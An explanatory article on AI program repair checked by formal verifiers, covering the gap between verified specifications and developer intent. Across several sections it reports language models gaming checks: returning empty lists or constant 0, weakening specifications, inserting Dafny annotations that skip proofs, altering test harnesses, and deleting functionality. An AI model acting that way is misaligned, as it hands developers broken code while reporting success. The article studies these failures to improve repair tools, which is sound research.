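# Whether AI code repair checked by a formal verifier preserves what the developer intended

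## Program repair, formal properties and unstated intent

Automated program repair uses software to change a faulty program so that it passes some check. The change is called a patch. Many current systems use a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code from a prompt, to write the patch. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) compares 66 such systems. Repair tools commonly check a patch by running tests. Some instead use a formal verifier, which tries to prove that the code meets a written specification on every input the specification allows.

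A proof of this kind covers inputs that nobody thought of testing, but it establishes only the properties written in the specification. Much of what developers want from their programs appears in no specification, so a patch can pass the verifier while changing some of that behaviour. How much this matters depends on what the specification contains and whether the rest of the developer's intent can be found elsewhere.

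### The repair loop

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) defines a repair loop as a process in which a system generates code, validates it, and returns any failure to the model for another attempt, until a version passes or the attempts run out. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 64 tools for fixing security vulnerabilities and found that they likewise analyze the fault, generate a patch and validate it. The survey calls a patch that has passed validation "plausible", because the validation may have been too weak to show that the patch fixes anything. One persistent risk of the method, according to *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), is that a patch suppresses a symptom without meeting the intended specification.

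*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (Wu, Mendes and Abreu, 2025) presents a tool that finds faulty lines, has a language model rewrite them, and checks the result with the verifier built into the Dafny programming language. In the worked example, a function should return the absolute value of an integer, but for a negative x it returns x·1 instead of −x. The tool works out what is true at each return statement and uses the verifier to check whether that implies the specification. On the negative branch it does not, so the tool flags the line and sends it to the model with the surrounding method. The model generates `return -x;`, the tool inserts the line, and the verifier accepts the program. If the verifier rejects a patch, the tool tries again, up to three times per line. With GPT-4o mini, the best of the four models tested, the tool reached a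 repair success rate of 74.18%, where success means that the verifier accepted the patch. Wu and colleagues assume that the specification is correct.

After a failed verification, the model often gets an error message from which it has to infer the cause. According to *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026), it is more useful to return a counterexample, which is a concrete program state in which something the verifier had to prove is false. In *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe ESBMC-AI, a repair loop for C programs that puts the source code, the violated property, the stack trace and the counterexample into the prompt, then runs the verifier on the model's proposed fix.

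### What a verifier proves

The Viper Project's *Basic Specifications*, a tutorial page for a verifier of Go programs named Gobra, uses the absolute-value function too, this time on 32-bit integers. In plain notation:

```
requires   x is not -2147483648
ensures    r is at least 0, and r is either x or -x

abs(x), returning r:
    if x is negative, return -x
    otherwise return x
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, a condition on the input that every caller must satisfy and the function can rely on. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, a condition that the function must satisfy when it returns. Together they are the function's specification.

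Tests of the absolute-value function on −5, 0 and 1 all give the right answer, but thousands more could pass and still miss the one input that fails. The 32-bit integers include one more negative number than positive ones, so negating the smallest of them overflows and the function returns a negative number. Gobra finds this without anyone supplying the input. Lahiri (2026) states in *Intent Formalization* that testing checks a specification against finitely many inputs, while a proof checks it against all possible inputs. The tutorial then deals with the failure by adding the precondition without changing the code, so the function behaves exactly as before, but its callers must now satisfy the precondition.

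Logicians write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {P} Q {R}: if the precondition P holds before the statements Q run, and Q terminates, then the postcondition R holds afterwards. The verifier breaks the triple into proof obligations, each a single logical claim that it must prove before it accepts the program. For the negative branch of the function above, one obligation is

(x < 0 and x ≠ −2³¹ and r = −x) implies (r ≥ 0 and (r = x or r = −x)).

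Dafny translates its proof obligations into formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover, which either confirms that they hold for all values or produces a counterexample.

Loops make this harder because they may run any number of times. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. The verifier must prove both facts and that the invariant implies the postcondition once the loop exits. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows iterative repair through such proofs in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One of its example programs adds up 1 + 2 + … + n, with the invariant that the running total equals the mathematical sum so far. Verus at first reported five obligations proved and one error. When the repair system worked on the failing invariant first, it reached nine proved and no errors after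 five rounds. When it worked on a possible overflow first, the result stayed at five proved and one error until the system used up its allotted rounds.

A failed proof obligation does not necessarily mean the code is wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that the program may only lack the annotations needed to prove it correct. The official guide to Dafny gives two main causes of failure, a mismatch between code and specification and a verifier that is not "clever" enough to find the proof, and says that telling them apart can be difficult. When there is a mismatch, the specification may be at fault, a case that *Leveraging Large Language Models to Boost Dafny's Developers Productivity* (2024) says most repair research leaves out. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that their verifier for scripts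 in Ansible, a system-configuration language, proved correct code correct in 83% of cases on a set of 21 tasks. In the remaining cases, a repair loop would have sent the model back to change a program that was already correct.

### Narrow properties, full specifications and bounded checks

Some properties make sense for almost any program. Dafny proves that code never divides by zero, follows a null reference or reads past the end of an array, even where the programmer has written no postcondition. A person can state these narrow properties without knowing what the program is for, which makes them attractive for old code with no specification. Writing a full functional specification does require that knowledge, because the specification defines which results are acceptable for each input.

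Many specifications only partly describe what a program should do. The Dafny guide begins with a single postcondition for the absolute-value function, that the result is never negative. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this condition and never crashes. To rule that function out, the guide adds that a non-negative input must be returned unchanged and a negative input must be returned with its sign reversed. The specification then allows only the absolute value.

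A verifier's result depends on how long an execution it examines as well as which property it checks. Bounded model checking, the technique at the core of ESBMC, unrolls the program up to a fixed depth k, negates the property, and gives the resulting formula to a solver. Any solution is an execution that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for every execution within the bound but may fail in longer ones. Suppose a loop writes one item per pass into a buffer with 100 slots and never checks for the end. A check of 20 passes would miss the error, because the loop first writes outside the buffer on pass 101. A related method, k-induction, can cover executions of every length by showing that the property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next.

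Dantas and colleagues, one of whom is ESBMC's lead developer, report that the ESBMC-AI loop repaired up to 80% of buffer-overflow and pointer faults. They state that a repair that passes satisfies the checked property within the verifier's bound, but that this does not guarantee the program does everything it was meant to do.

### The specification gap

Let S be the set of programs the specification accepts, and I the set of programs the developer would accept. A successful verification shows that the patched program is in S, or something weaker if the check is bounded. The question is whether the patched program is in I.

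This formulation follows Councilman and colleagues, who define a program as correct if and only if it belongs to the set of programs the user intends. They use a set because several programs can serve equally well. For example, a user who wants to copy a code repository with the tool git may accept either a script that installs git first or one that assumes git is already installed. No tool can test whether a program belongs to I, because that set exists only in the user's mind. Logic determines membership in S, although a given verifier cannot always find the proof.

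The specification gap is the difference between S and I, and it has two parts. Programs in S but outside I are those the specification wrongly allows. Lahiri gives the example of a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two arrays share. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbade repeats, but it did not require the result to contain all the shared elements, so a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

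Programs in I but outside S are acceptable to the developer, but the specification rejects them. Another of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one developer wants 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. A postcondition that allows only numbers occurring once in the input suits the second developer, but it rejects the program the first developer wanted and accepts one they did not. The Gobra function is a more extreme case. Without its precondition, no program that returns an answer can satisfy the specification, because the absolute value of the smallest 32-bit integer does not fit in 32 bits. The ordinary function would still suit a developer whose code never passes that value.

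Councilman and colleagues expect S to contain I when the user's description is good and its translation into a specification is right, so that the only remaining error is accepting bad programs. This assumes a careful specification, and in the duplicates example a simple misreading breaks the assumption. People are more likely to notice when a specification rejects good programs than when it accepts bad ones. If it rejects good programs, the repair loop stalls or returns something odd, which gives a person a reason to look. If it accepts bad ones, the verifier reports success, as it would for a good patch. A faithful specification accepts the intended behaviour and rejects departures from it. Narrow properties are by design far from faithful, since many programs that never crash do nothing useful.

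### Where the intent can be found

The old code is the largest record of what the developer intended. Most of what a program does on most inputs is presumably what its developer wanted, even if no document mentions it. But the code also contains the fault, and the rules it follows are seldom explicit. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known bugs, each a violation of some rule the software should have obeyed. The model found 11 when it reviewed the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. With a second method, in which the model reasons informally towards a proof of correctness, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. Some of the gain may come from the hint about where to look, and finding a bug is a different task from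 repairing one. Even so, a capable model with the whole source code missed about half the bugs when it had to infer the rule.

Tests record intent as particular inputs with their expected results. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated security repair, a patch counted as correct if the crashing input no longer crashed the program and the project's functional tests still passed. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reuses that setting and includes a prompt that also tells the model to preserve all existing functionality. The tests enforce that instruction only for the inputs they contain.

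Documentation, unlike tests, can describe behaviour in general terms, but nothing ensures that it stays accurate. The Dafny guide notes that someone can change a method without updating the comment above it. Documentation can also be too brief. Councilman and colleagues considered using the descriptive labels in Ansible scripts as statements of purpose, but found them often too terse to describe the desired behaviour.

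The issue report, in which a user or developer describes the fault, is usually the most direct statement of what the repair should achieve, but it is often incomplete. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 reports that experts had marked as underspecified, from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. A third of them did not make clear what behaviour should replace the faulty one, and 37% lacked guidance on how to implement the change. Because the sample included only underspecified reports, these shares do not measure how common such reports are. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), coding models could ask about such gaps. One question was whether a fault in the handling of properties was specific to properties or general, which determines how much of the program a patch should change.

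Other programs that call the code also depend on its behavior, in ways their developers may never have told anyone about. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) notes that a stricter input check can reject data that worked before, and that fixing a memory-safety fault can change a program's timing. Either change may be harmless inside the patched library but break something outside it.

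The developer's own judgement remains, but some of it forms only when a question calls for it. In an example from Councilman and colleagues, a user asks for a file at a certain path without specifying its contents, owner or permissions. The user may know what they want for some of these and never have considered the others. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for such cases by finding inputs on which candidate programs disagree and showing them to the user. In Lahiri's example, the user asks for the shared elements of two lists, and TiCoder proposes that 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user says no, which eliminates every candidate that keeps repeats. The original request gave a verifier no basis for rejecting those candidates.

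## How a repair can satisfy its specification and change what the program does

The specification gap is easiest to measure in a function with few enough inputs to count. Suppose a function computes x as a percentage of y using whole-number division, 100·x/y, which drops the remainder. Both x and y range from 0 to 255, so there are 65,536 input pairs, and the function crashes on the 256 where y is 0. The only stated requirement is that it never divides by zero. The calling code relies on it returning −1 when there is no data. No real percentage here is negative, so −1 is unambiguous, but nobody has written this convention down.

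### Five patches for one division

A verifier accepts all five of these patches.

| Patch | Result when y is 0 | Right answers changed | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return −1 when y is 0 | −1 | 0 | unchanged |
| Return 0 when y is 0 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Replace y by 1 when it is 0 | 100·x | 0 | unchanged |
| Always return 0 | 0 | 64,815 | unchanged |
| Add the precondition that y is not 0 | crash, if a caller ignores the precondition | 0 | changed |

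The original function has one proof obligation, that y is not 0 when the program reaches the division. Returning early when y is 0, with either −1 or 0, lets only non-zero values reach the division. Replacing y with 1 makes the divisor non-zero just before the division. A function that always returns 0 contains no division, so the obligation disappears. The precondition lets the verifier assume that y is not 0, which it could not prove.

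"Always return 0" changes the most correct answers. The old function was right on all 65,280 pairs with y above 0. It already returned 0 on 465 of them, where 100·x is smaller than y. These are the 255 pairs with x = 0, the 155 with x = 1 and y from 101 to 255, and the 55 with x = 2 and y from 201 to 255. From x = 3 upwards, 100·x exceeds every possible y. The patch therefore changes the other 64,815 answers, or 99.3% of those that were right.

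Returning 0 only when y is 0 changes none of those answers, but a caller that receives 0 can no longer tell missing data from a small x. Replacing y with 1 is just as hard to notice, because x = 40 and y = 0 then gives 4,000, which is also the correct result for x = 40 and y = 1. Any average that includes this result will be wrong too.

A fuller specification would narrow the choice of repairs. It could include the postcondition that the result equals 100·x/y whenever y is not 0, or it could require behaviour preservation, meaning that a patch leaves results unchanged wherever the old program was right. Either requirement rejects "always return 0", but neither determines whether to return −1, 0 or 100·x for the 256 pairs where y is 0, for which the old function had no result to preserve. Someone who knows what the callers expect has to specify the result for those pairs.

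The precondition makes callers responsible for ensuring that y is not 0. If the verifier also checks their code, it must now prove this at every call, and verification fails there until someone adds a check and decides how to handle missing data. If the callers are outside the verified code, nothing enforces the precondition, and the program crashes on the same 256 pairs as before.

Nothing in a repair loop favors the patch that returns −1 over other patches that verify. Wu and colleagues' tool adds each patch that Dafny verifies to a list of validated patches, then moves on to the next suspicious line. For the division function, such a list could contain the right patch and several wrong ones, with nothing to show which one is right.

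### What an accepted patch can change

A program that deletes functionality can pass verification even when the specification is meant to describe the whole task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of problems in which a language model must write code and prove that it meets a given specification, includes a function for sorting a list and removing duplicates. The specification requires the result to be in order. It also requires that a number appear in the result if and only if it appears in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The model wrote a program that returns the empty list. Because an empty list contains no numbers, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number, and the condition holds. The empty list also counts as sorted, so the proof checker accepted the program.

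A patch may instead reject input that the program should accept. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes this as a common outcome of security repair, in which the patch removes the vulnerability but adds input checks that are too strict for legitimate requests. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMechanic*, give an example from their own tool, which inserts a guard that stops a program just before it accesses memory outside a buffer. In one program that accessed element i of an array, the guard should have compared i with the array's length, but the language model ended the permitted range just before element i. Element i always lies outside that range, so every run that reaches the guard stops there. A proof that the program never reads or writes out of bounds at that point would still succeed, because the access never happens.

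Some patches turn an error into a plausible wrong value, as replacing y with 1 does. Zheng and colleagues found patches by two other tools, PatchAgent and San2Patch, that silently discard or truncate malformed input. Before the patch, the program crashed, so someone could see that something was wrong, but the patched program continues with incomplete data.

Side effects are harder to specify than return values because a program can have so many. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a patch meant to ensure that a shop's payment software records any transfer it abandons that might still go through. An early draft issued refunds automatically. The owner objected because the shop software had no refund permissions for individual employees. Refunds issued there would run with the system's own authority, so every employee would be able to issue them,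 whereas the payment provider's website required a separate login. According to the study, the formal apparatus could not have identified this constraint.

A re-check of the same patch did find another side effect. On some recovery paths, the software records a partially approved payment before a new check can reject it, then declines the payment and flags it for a manual refund. The order of those operations is visible in the code, whereas the rule about who may issue refunds was part of how the business worked.

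Specifications also often omit memory use. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined patches that earlier repair systems had accepted based on tests. Some patches for Wireshark and PHP eliminated memory errors by removing the statements that release memory. The programs then passed the tests, but this kind of change typically makes a program use more and more memory as it runs. A specification that forbids only invalid memory accesses would allow this change.

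Patches can also change how a program reports errors. The web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting. Qi and colleagues examined patches that removed this check, and they count the change as a possible benefit because the server now starts. However, an administrator who misspells a setting may no longer find out. The guards in CodeMechanic end the program with exit code 0, which by convention means success, so a script that checks only the exit code would treat a stopped run as successful.

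### Specifications that hold vacuously

The specification requires every division in the program to have a non-zero divisor, so "always return 0" passes vacuously because it contains no divisions. An impossible precondition has a similar effect. If the precondition required y to be less than 0, no input from 0 to 255 would satisfy it, and any postcondition would hold, because a Hoare triple covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition. A postcondition that is true of every result also leaves nothing to prove about the answer.

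Many postconditions that aren't empty still rule out very little. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition for it that covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be some capital letter. A patch that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it. The verifier accepts this specification for the original function, and it also accepts one whose whole postcondition is "true".

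In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often verified programs have no postcondition. Using an earlier project's prompt, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten Dafny programs for each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination but nothing general about the answer. On two other problem sets, 90.4% and 89.4% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

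The prompt may explain much of this. Its example has no postcondition and puts the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The programs were mostly good, with 92.6% of the attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests. A missing postcondition is therefore no sign that the code is wrong, but it means that verification adds little to what the tests already show.

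In the same study, only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that this count leaves out useful postconditions written directly into the program, so the other 98.1% are not necessarily vacuous, and that it includes references to predicates that are always true.

Their own system enforces such a reference in every component it verifies. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Possible causes include weak specifications, faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests.

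Checks that involve no proof can also be vacuous. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, studied the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is missing, so an agent can pass by deleting the file it was working on. They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown source. The count comes from a single catalogue, but it shows that reviewers can overlook this defect many times.

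### Exploiting a specification and altering it

The program that returns an empty list is an example of specification hacking, which means satisfying a weak but unaltered specification without doing the intended task. A program that always returns 0 is another example. Specification tampering instead means passing the verifier by weakening the specification or by assuming what the program should prove.

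The two call for different defences. A reviewer can find tampering by comparing the specification before and after the repair. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) made this comparison for a verifier that needs extra annotations in the code to complete a proof. Language models supplied the annotations, and the researchers labelled each precondition and postcondition as equivalent to the original, strengthened, weakened or otherwise different. They also recorded whether the source code had changed, to make sure that a model had not proved a different and perhaps trivial property.

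A weaker postcondition guarantees callers less, while a stronger precondition requires more of them, as in the division example. Comparing only preconditions and postconditions can miss tampering elsewhere. Vempaty and colleagues note that two Dafny annotations, `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`, can bypass proof obligations. A patch that adds one of them may leave every stated condition unchanged.

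None of these comparisons detects specification hacking, because the specification has not changed. To detect it, someone has to examine what the specification allows or what the patched program does.

Some changes to a specification are legitimate. The Gobra tutorial added a precondition to the absolute-value function because one input has no correct 32-bit answer. In the division example, the callers expect a particular answer, so the precondition is avoidable. A developer who knows that every caller already checks y might still prefer the precondition. The problem arises when a repair system can make that decision without the developer, because the verifier will accept either choice.

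A patch checked by a test instead of a proof can pass by altering the test program. Zheng and colleagues describe a memory fault in a video decoder exposed by a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. PatchAgent changed how the harness allocated its buffers, which stopped the crash but left the fault in the decoder. The same change could also pass a proof that covered the decoder only as this harness calls it.

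### Patches that only delete code

Deletion was already a problem for program repair before language models wrote patches. Qi and colleagues studied three systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, that changed a program and kept any version that passed its tests. Earlier publications credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found that it had correctly patched only two.

Part of the difference came from faulty checks. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 reported patches gave the right output on the test suite's own inputs. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0. For PHP, the patched interpreter ran the test script itself, so a patch could break the interpreter in a way that made the script appear to succeed.

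Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, made either by removing a statement or block or by inserting a return or exit that skips the rest. The same was true of 37 of 44 patches for RSRepair and 22 of 27 for AE. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which brought back an old vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code.

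Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how far deletion alone would go. It can only remove statements, force a branch to go one way, or insert a return. In a function that returns an integer, Kali tries both `return 0` and `return -1`, so its candidates for the division function would include "always return 0". Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. A few faults do call for a deletion, and Kali's patches were correct for three defects, compared with two for GenProg and three for AE.

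Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two defects. After they added a test for each of those defects, it produced none. The better tests stopped bad patches, but GenProg could not find good ones to replace them. Language models can write a far wider range of changes, so they may do better when a check becomes stricter, but they can still delete code to pass a check that has not been made stricter.

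*Verifix* (Ahmed, Fan and colleagues, 2022) states that deletion alone can repair about 50% of faulty student programs under a weak check. The figure comes from *MACER* (Chhatbar, Ahmed and Kar, 2020), where the programs had failed to compile and success meant only that the repaired version compiled. The simplest method tested there deleted every line for which the compiler reported an error. It "repaired" 48% of the programs, compared with 27% and 44% for two of the machine-learning tools and 56% for MACER.

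On another set of student programs, each with a fault in a single line, the deletion method's first suggestion matched the student's own fix in 4% of cases, compared with about 60% for MACER. Matching the student's fix is a strict test, since a different fix may be equally good, but it better indicates how few deletions did what the student wanted. The 48% therefore reflects an extremely weak check, and does not show that half of faulty programs would pass their tests, or a verifier, after a deletion.

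### An audit of patches that passed exploit replay

In a recent study of patches written by language models, Zheng and colleagues ran CodeMechanic, PatchAgent and San2Patch on 101 real memory faults from open-source projects, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to five attempts per fault. A patch passed if the input that had triggered the fault no longer produced the reported error, so passing proved nothing about other inputs. The researchers then examined all the passing patches by hand and compared them with the developers' own repairs.

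| Tool | Passed replay | Acceptable | Acceptable and equivalent to the developer's repair | Broke intended functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 | 13 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 | 28 |

Of CodeMechanic's 17 equivalent patches, six did exactly what the developer's repair did, and the other 11 did the same but added harmless checks. Its 17 other acceptable patches stopped the dangerous access without doing everything the developer's repair did. Across the three tools, 58 of the 132 patches that passed replay (44%) broke something the program was supposed to do.

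The audit's definition of "acceptable" is generous. It includes patches that stop the program when it meets malformed input. CodeMechanic's patches are designed to do this, as a temporary defence while developers prepare a proper repair. The definition also covers four PatchAgent patches and six San2Patch patches that block the access but may silently mishandle malformed input. The team was judging its own tool alongside two competitors, and the language model dates from June 2025, so newer models might produce a better mix of patches.

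A proof of memory safety would have caught some of the failures that replay missed. In one case, CodeMechanic's guard compared the end of the buffer with a fixed address copied from the observed run, instead of with the address the program was about to access. The guard worked in the replay, but the buffer may be somewhere else in the next run, leaving the fault exploitable. A verifier that checked every run would reject that patch, but it would accept the guard whose permitted range ended just before element i, even though that guard also stops valid runs.

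## The view that a machine-checked proof is the best test of a repair

CodeMechanic's fixed-address guard passed exploit replay because a replay tries one input in one run. One response to such failures is to require a machine-checked proof. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, argues for this in the benchmarks that rank coding models. The reasoning applies equally when a repair tool must accept or reject a patch.

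### The case for proof over tests

If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of its inputs and a tester picks k inputs at random, all k tests pass with probability (1 − ε)^k. When a fault affects one input in 10,000, 1,000 tests miss it about 90% of the time, and bringing that below 5% takes roughly 30,000 tests. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that testers usually choose their inputs more carefully, but a carefully chosen test still targets a fault somebody anticipated. Java's standard binary search contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade. It added the two ends of the search range before halving the sum, and no test used an array large enough to trigger the bug. A proof, in contrast, has "zero sampling error with respect to the stated formal specification".

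Stricter tests catch more real errors but still miss some. When researchers extended the tests for HumanEval, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the extended ones. An audit of SWE-bench flagged 55.36% of the solutions it examined as suspicious.

Another advantage is that people can read and criticise a specification. A test suite gives expected results for some examples, and the reader has to guess the rule behind them. Reviewers may dispute whether a specification captures the developer's intent, but according to Amrollahi and colleagues they "cannot disagree about what the spec literally says". For example, if a specification requires a percentage function to return 100·x/y whenever y is not 0, a reader can see that it leaves the case y = 0 open. That gap is harder to notice in a list of tests with positive values of y.

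The third argument for this view is that a failed proof can show what is wrong with the code. Amrollahi and colleagues demonstrate this on six old bugs from SWE-bench, using Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One bug was in the derangement generator of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement rearranges a list so that no position keeps its original element. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original list. It therefore accepted the list 1, 0 as a derangement of itself, because neither element matches the sorted list 0, 1. This code passed SymPy's own tests. The researchers wrote a specification requiring every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position. They proved in Lean that the developers' repair satisfies the specification, and they used a specific list as a counterexample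 to prove that the old code does not.

The six specifications had a median length of 28 lines, which suggests that writing them is manageable. But the researchers wrote them from issue reports that described the bugs, and chose these six for clarity from about twenty attempts. Anyone with the same information could have written a test for the list 1, 0. Unlike that test, the specification covers every list, but it does not require the code to accept every derangement, so a patch that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues point this out and explain that each specification deliberately targets only the rule that the bug broke.

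A failed proof is much less informative when the program is correct. In another experiment, Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write Lean programs for given specifications. Each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove its program correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. On Verina, a set of 189 small tasks, 142 of Claude Opus 4.6's programs passed the tests. The model proved 29 of them correct and none wrong, and found no proof either way for the other 113. GPT-5.1 proved 35 of its 136 test-passing programs correct and none wrong.

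Amrollahi and colleagues think most of the unresolved programs are correct. If so, a repair tool that required a proof would have discarded mostly correct programs. They expect stronger provers to resolve more of these cases, and say tests should remain in use.

### Repair against a written specification

Wu and colleagues' Dafny tool comes close to what this view recommends, because each program has a specification and the verifier determines which patches are accepted. At each return statement and loop boundary, the tool uses Hoare logic to work out what must be true there. It then has Dafny try to prove a lemma, a small statement that these facts imply the specification. If the proof fails, the tool marks the code as suspicious.

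The prompt tells the language model to correct the suspicious line "to ensure the program verifies successfully" and doesn't mention preserving other behaviour. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tool stops at the first patch that verifies or collects all that do, but either way a patch only has to verify in Dafny.

Wu and colleagues tested the tool on 3,104 faulty programs, which they made by introducing arithmetic faults into working Dafny programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus or altering a constant. The tool's list of suspicious lines included the altered line in 89.7% of these programs, but on average the tool flagged about half of the lines in one dataset and about 70% in the other.

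The 74.18% repair rate measures only whether Dafny accepted a patch. Wu and colleagues had introduced the faults themselves, so they could also compare patches with the original code. On the larger dataset, 80.78% of the successful patches matched the original line exactly. Some of the others may be equally good. For example, suppose a program should set s to 1 + 1 and then add 1, but a fault makes it start with 1 + 2. A patch can leave the first line alone and remove the later addition, and s still ends up as 3. The paper does not report how many of the other patches behaved like the original code.

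This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns an easy kind of repair. Each program had one fault in one arithmetic expression, and the changes that introduced these faults were meant to make verification fail. The experiment therefore left out faults that the specifications could not detect. Wu and colleagues also note that the models may have seen the correct programs during training.

### Repair from a counterexample

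ESBMC-AI checks narrow properties, such as the absence of overflows, so nobody has to write a specification for each program. *A New Era in Software Security*, by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, illustrates the repair process with a short program that sets x to 77, computes y = x³ = 456,533, and then squares y. The result is about 208 billion, but a signed 32-bit integer can hold at most about 2.1 billion. GPT-3.5 found nothing wrong with the program when asked. ESBMC reported an overflow in the multiplication on line 4. Given this report, GPT-3.5 replaced the variables with 64-bit integers, and ESBMC accepted the program.

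Counterexamples seem to help a lot. Tihanyi and colleagues report that language models fixed about 31–37% of faults without output from the verifier ESBMC and 80–90% with it. ESBMC also caught faulty patches that looked reasonable. When a program could write past the end of an array, models often raised the limit by one. In one case, ESBMC found the same fault after the patch, with a limit of 81 instead of 80.

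For the main experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to repair C programs from FormAI, a collection of AI-written programs. They selected 1,337 programs for manual review. The table shows how many of them ESBMC accepted after one round of repair.

| Fault | Programs | Accepted by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 |
| Buffer overflow when reading a file with `fscanf` | 241 | 220 |
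| Buffer overflow when reading input with `scanf` | 175 | 160 |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 |
| Use of a null pointer | 229 | 184 |
| Overflow in an addition | 73 | 52 |
| Memory that the program fails to release | 187 | 91 |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 |

ESBMC accepted 1,044 of the 1,337 patched programs, or 78%. Some failures came from faults that the first patch exposed. For instance, once a patch prevents (A + B) × 1000 from overflowing in the addition, the multiplication may overflow instead. A second round of repair raised the success rate for addition overflows to 88%.

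Dantas and colleagues put the success rate at up to 80% for buffer and pointer faults and about 41% for deadlocks and data races, which are faults in how parallel threads interact. The 41% figure is doubtful because a caption in their survey states that the source cited for it does not report rates for concurrency faults. Tihanyi and colleagues do report a rate of 41%, but for array indexes above the upper bound.

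In their experiment, success meant that ESBMC found no violation within ten seconds, with each loop unrolled only once. Because this bound is so low, the argument that a proof covers every input only partly applies.

Tihanyi and colleagues also asked whether patches disrupt a program's original workflow. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so at least three people with software engineering experience checked each patch. For the `scanf` faults, they report that all 160 accepted patches compiled and left the original behaviour unchanged. For most of the other faults, they mark the patches as human-verified but do not say how many, if any, the reviewers rejected for changing behaviour. An AI system had written the programs, so the reviewers had no developer to ask and had to infer the intended behaviour from the code.

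They also compared the complexity of the programs before and after repair, since a large change may indicate a bad patch. For `fscanf` faults, the average number of independent paths through the code rose from 4.61 to 5.62, about what one extra `if` statement would add. The comparison can help identify a drastic rewrite, but a small patch can still change what a program does.

Such changes are easy to miss, as one of the published patches shows. The original code reads a line of input, stores its length in `len`, and deletes the last character on the assumption that it is a newline. If the line has length 0, the code writes to position −1, outside the array. The patch checks that the read succeeded, that the line is not empty and that its last character is a newline. It also reduces `len` by one after deleting the newline, which the original code did not do, so any later code that uses `len`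 would get a different number. This change may be harmless or even an improvement, but ESBMC would accept the patch whether or not it is, as long as no later operation violated a checked property.

### Programmers working with a prover

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) used a prover to judge repairs made by people. They randomly assigned 29 volunteers to work with or without a language model. Four people in the language-model group did not take part, leaving 10 participants with GPT-4o mini and 15 without it. Each participant had up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language whose code includes preconditions and postconditions, called contracts. Both groups could check their repairs with AutoProof, a verifier for Eiffel.

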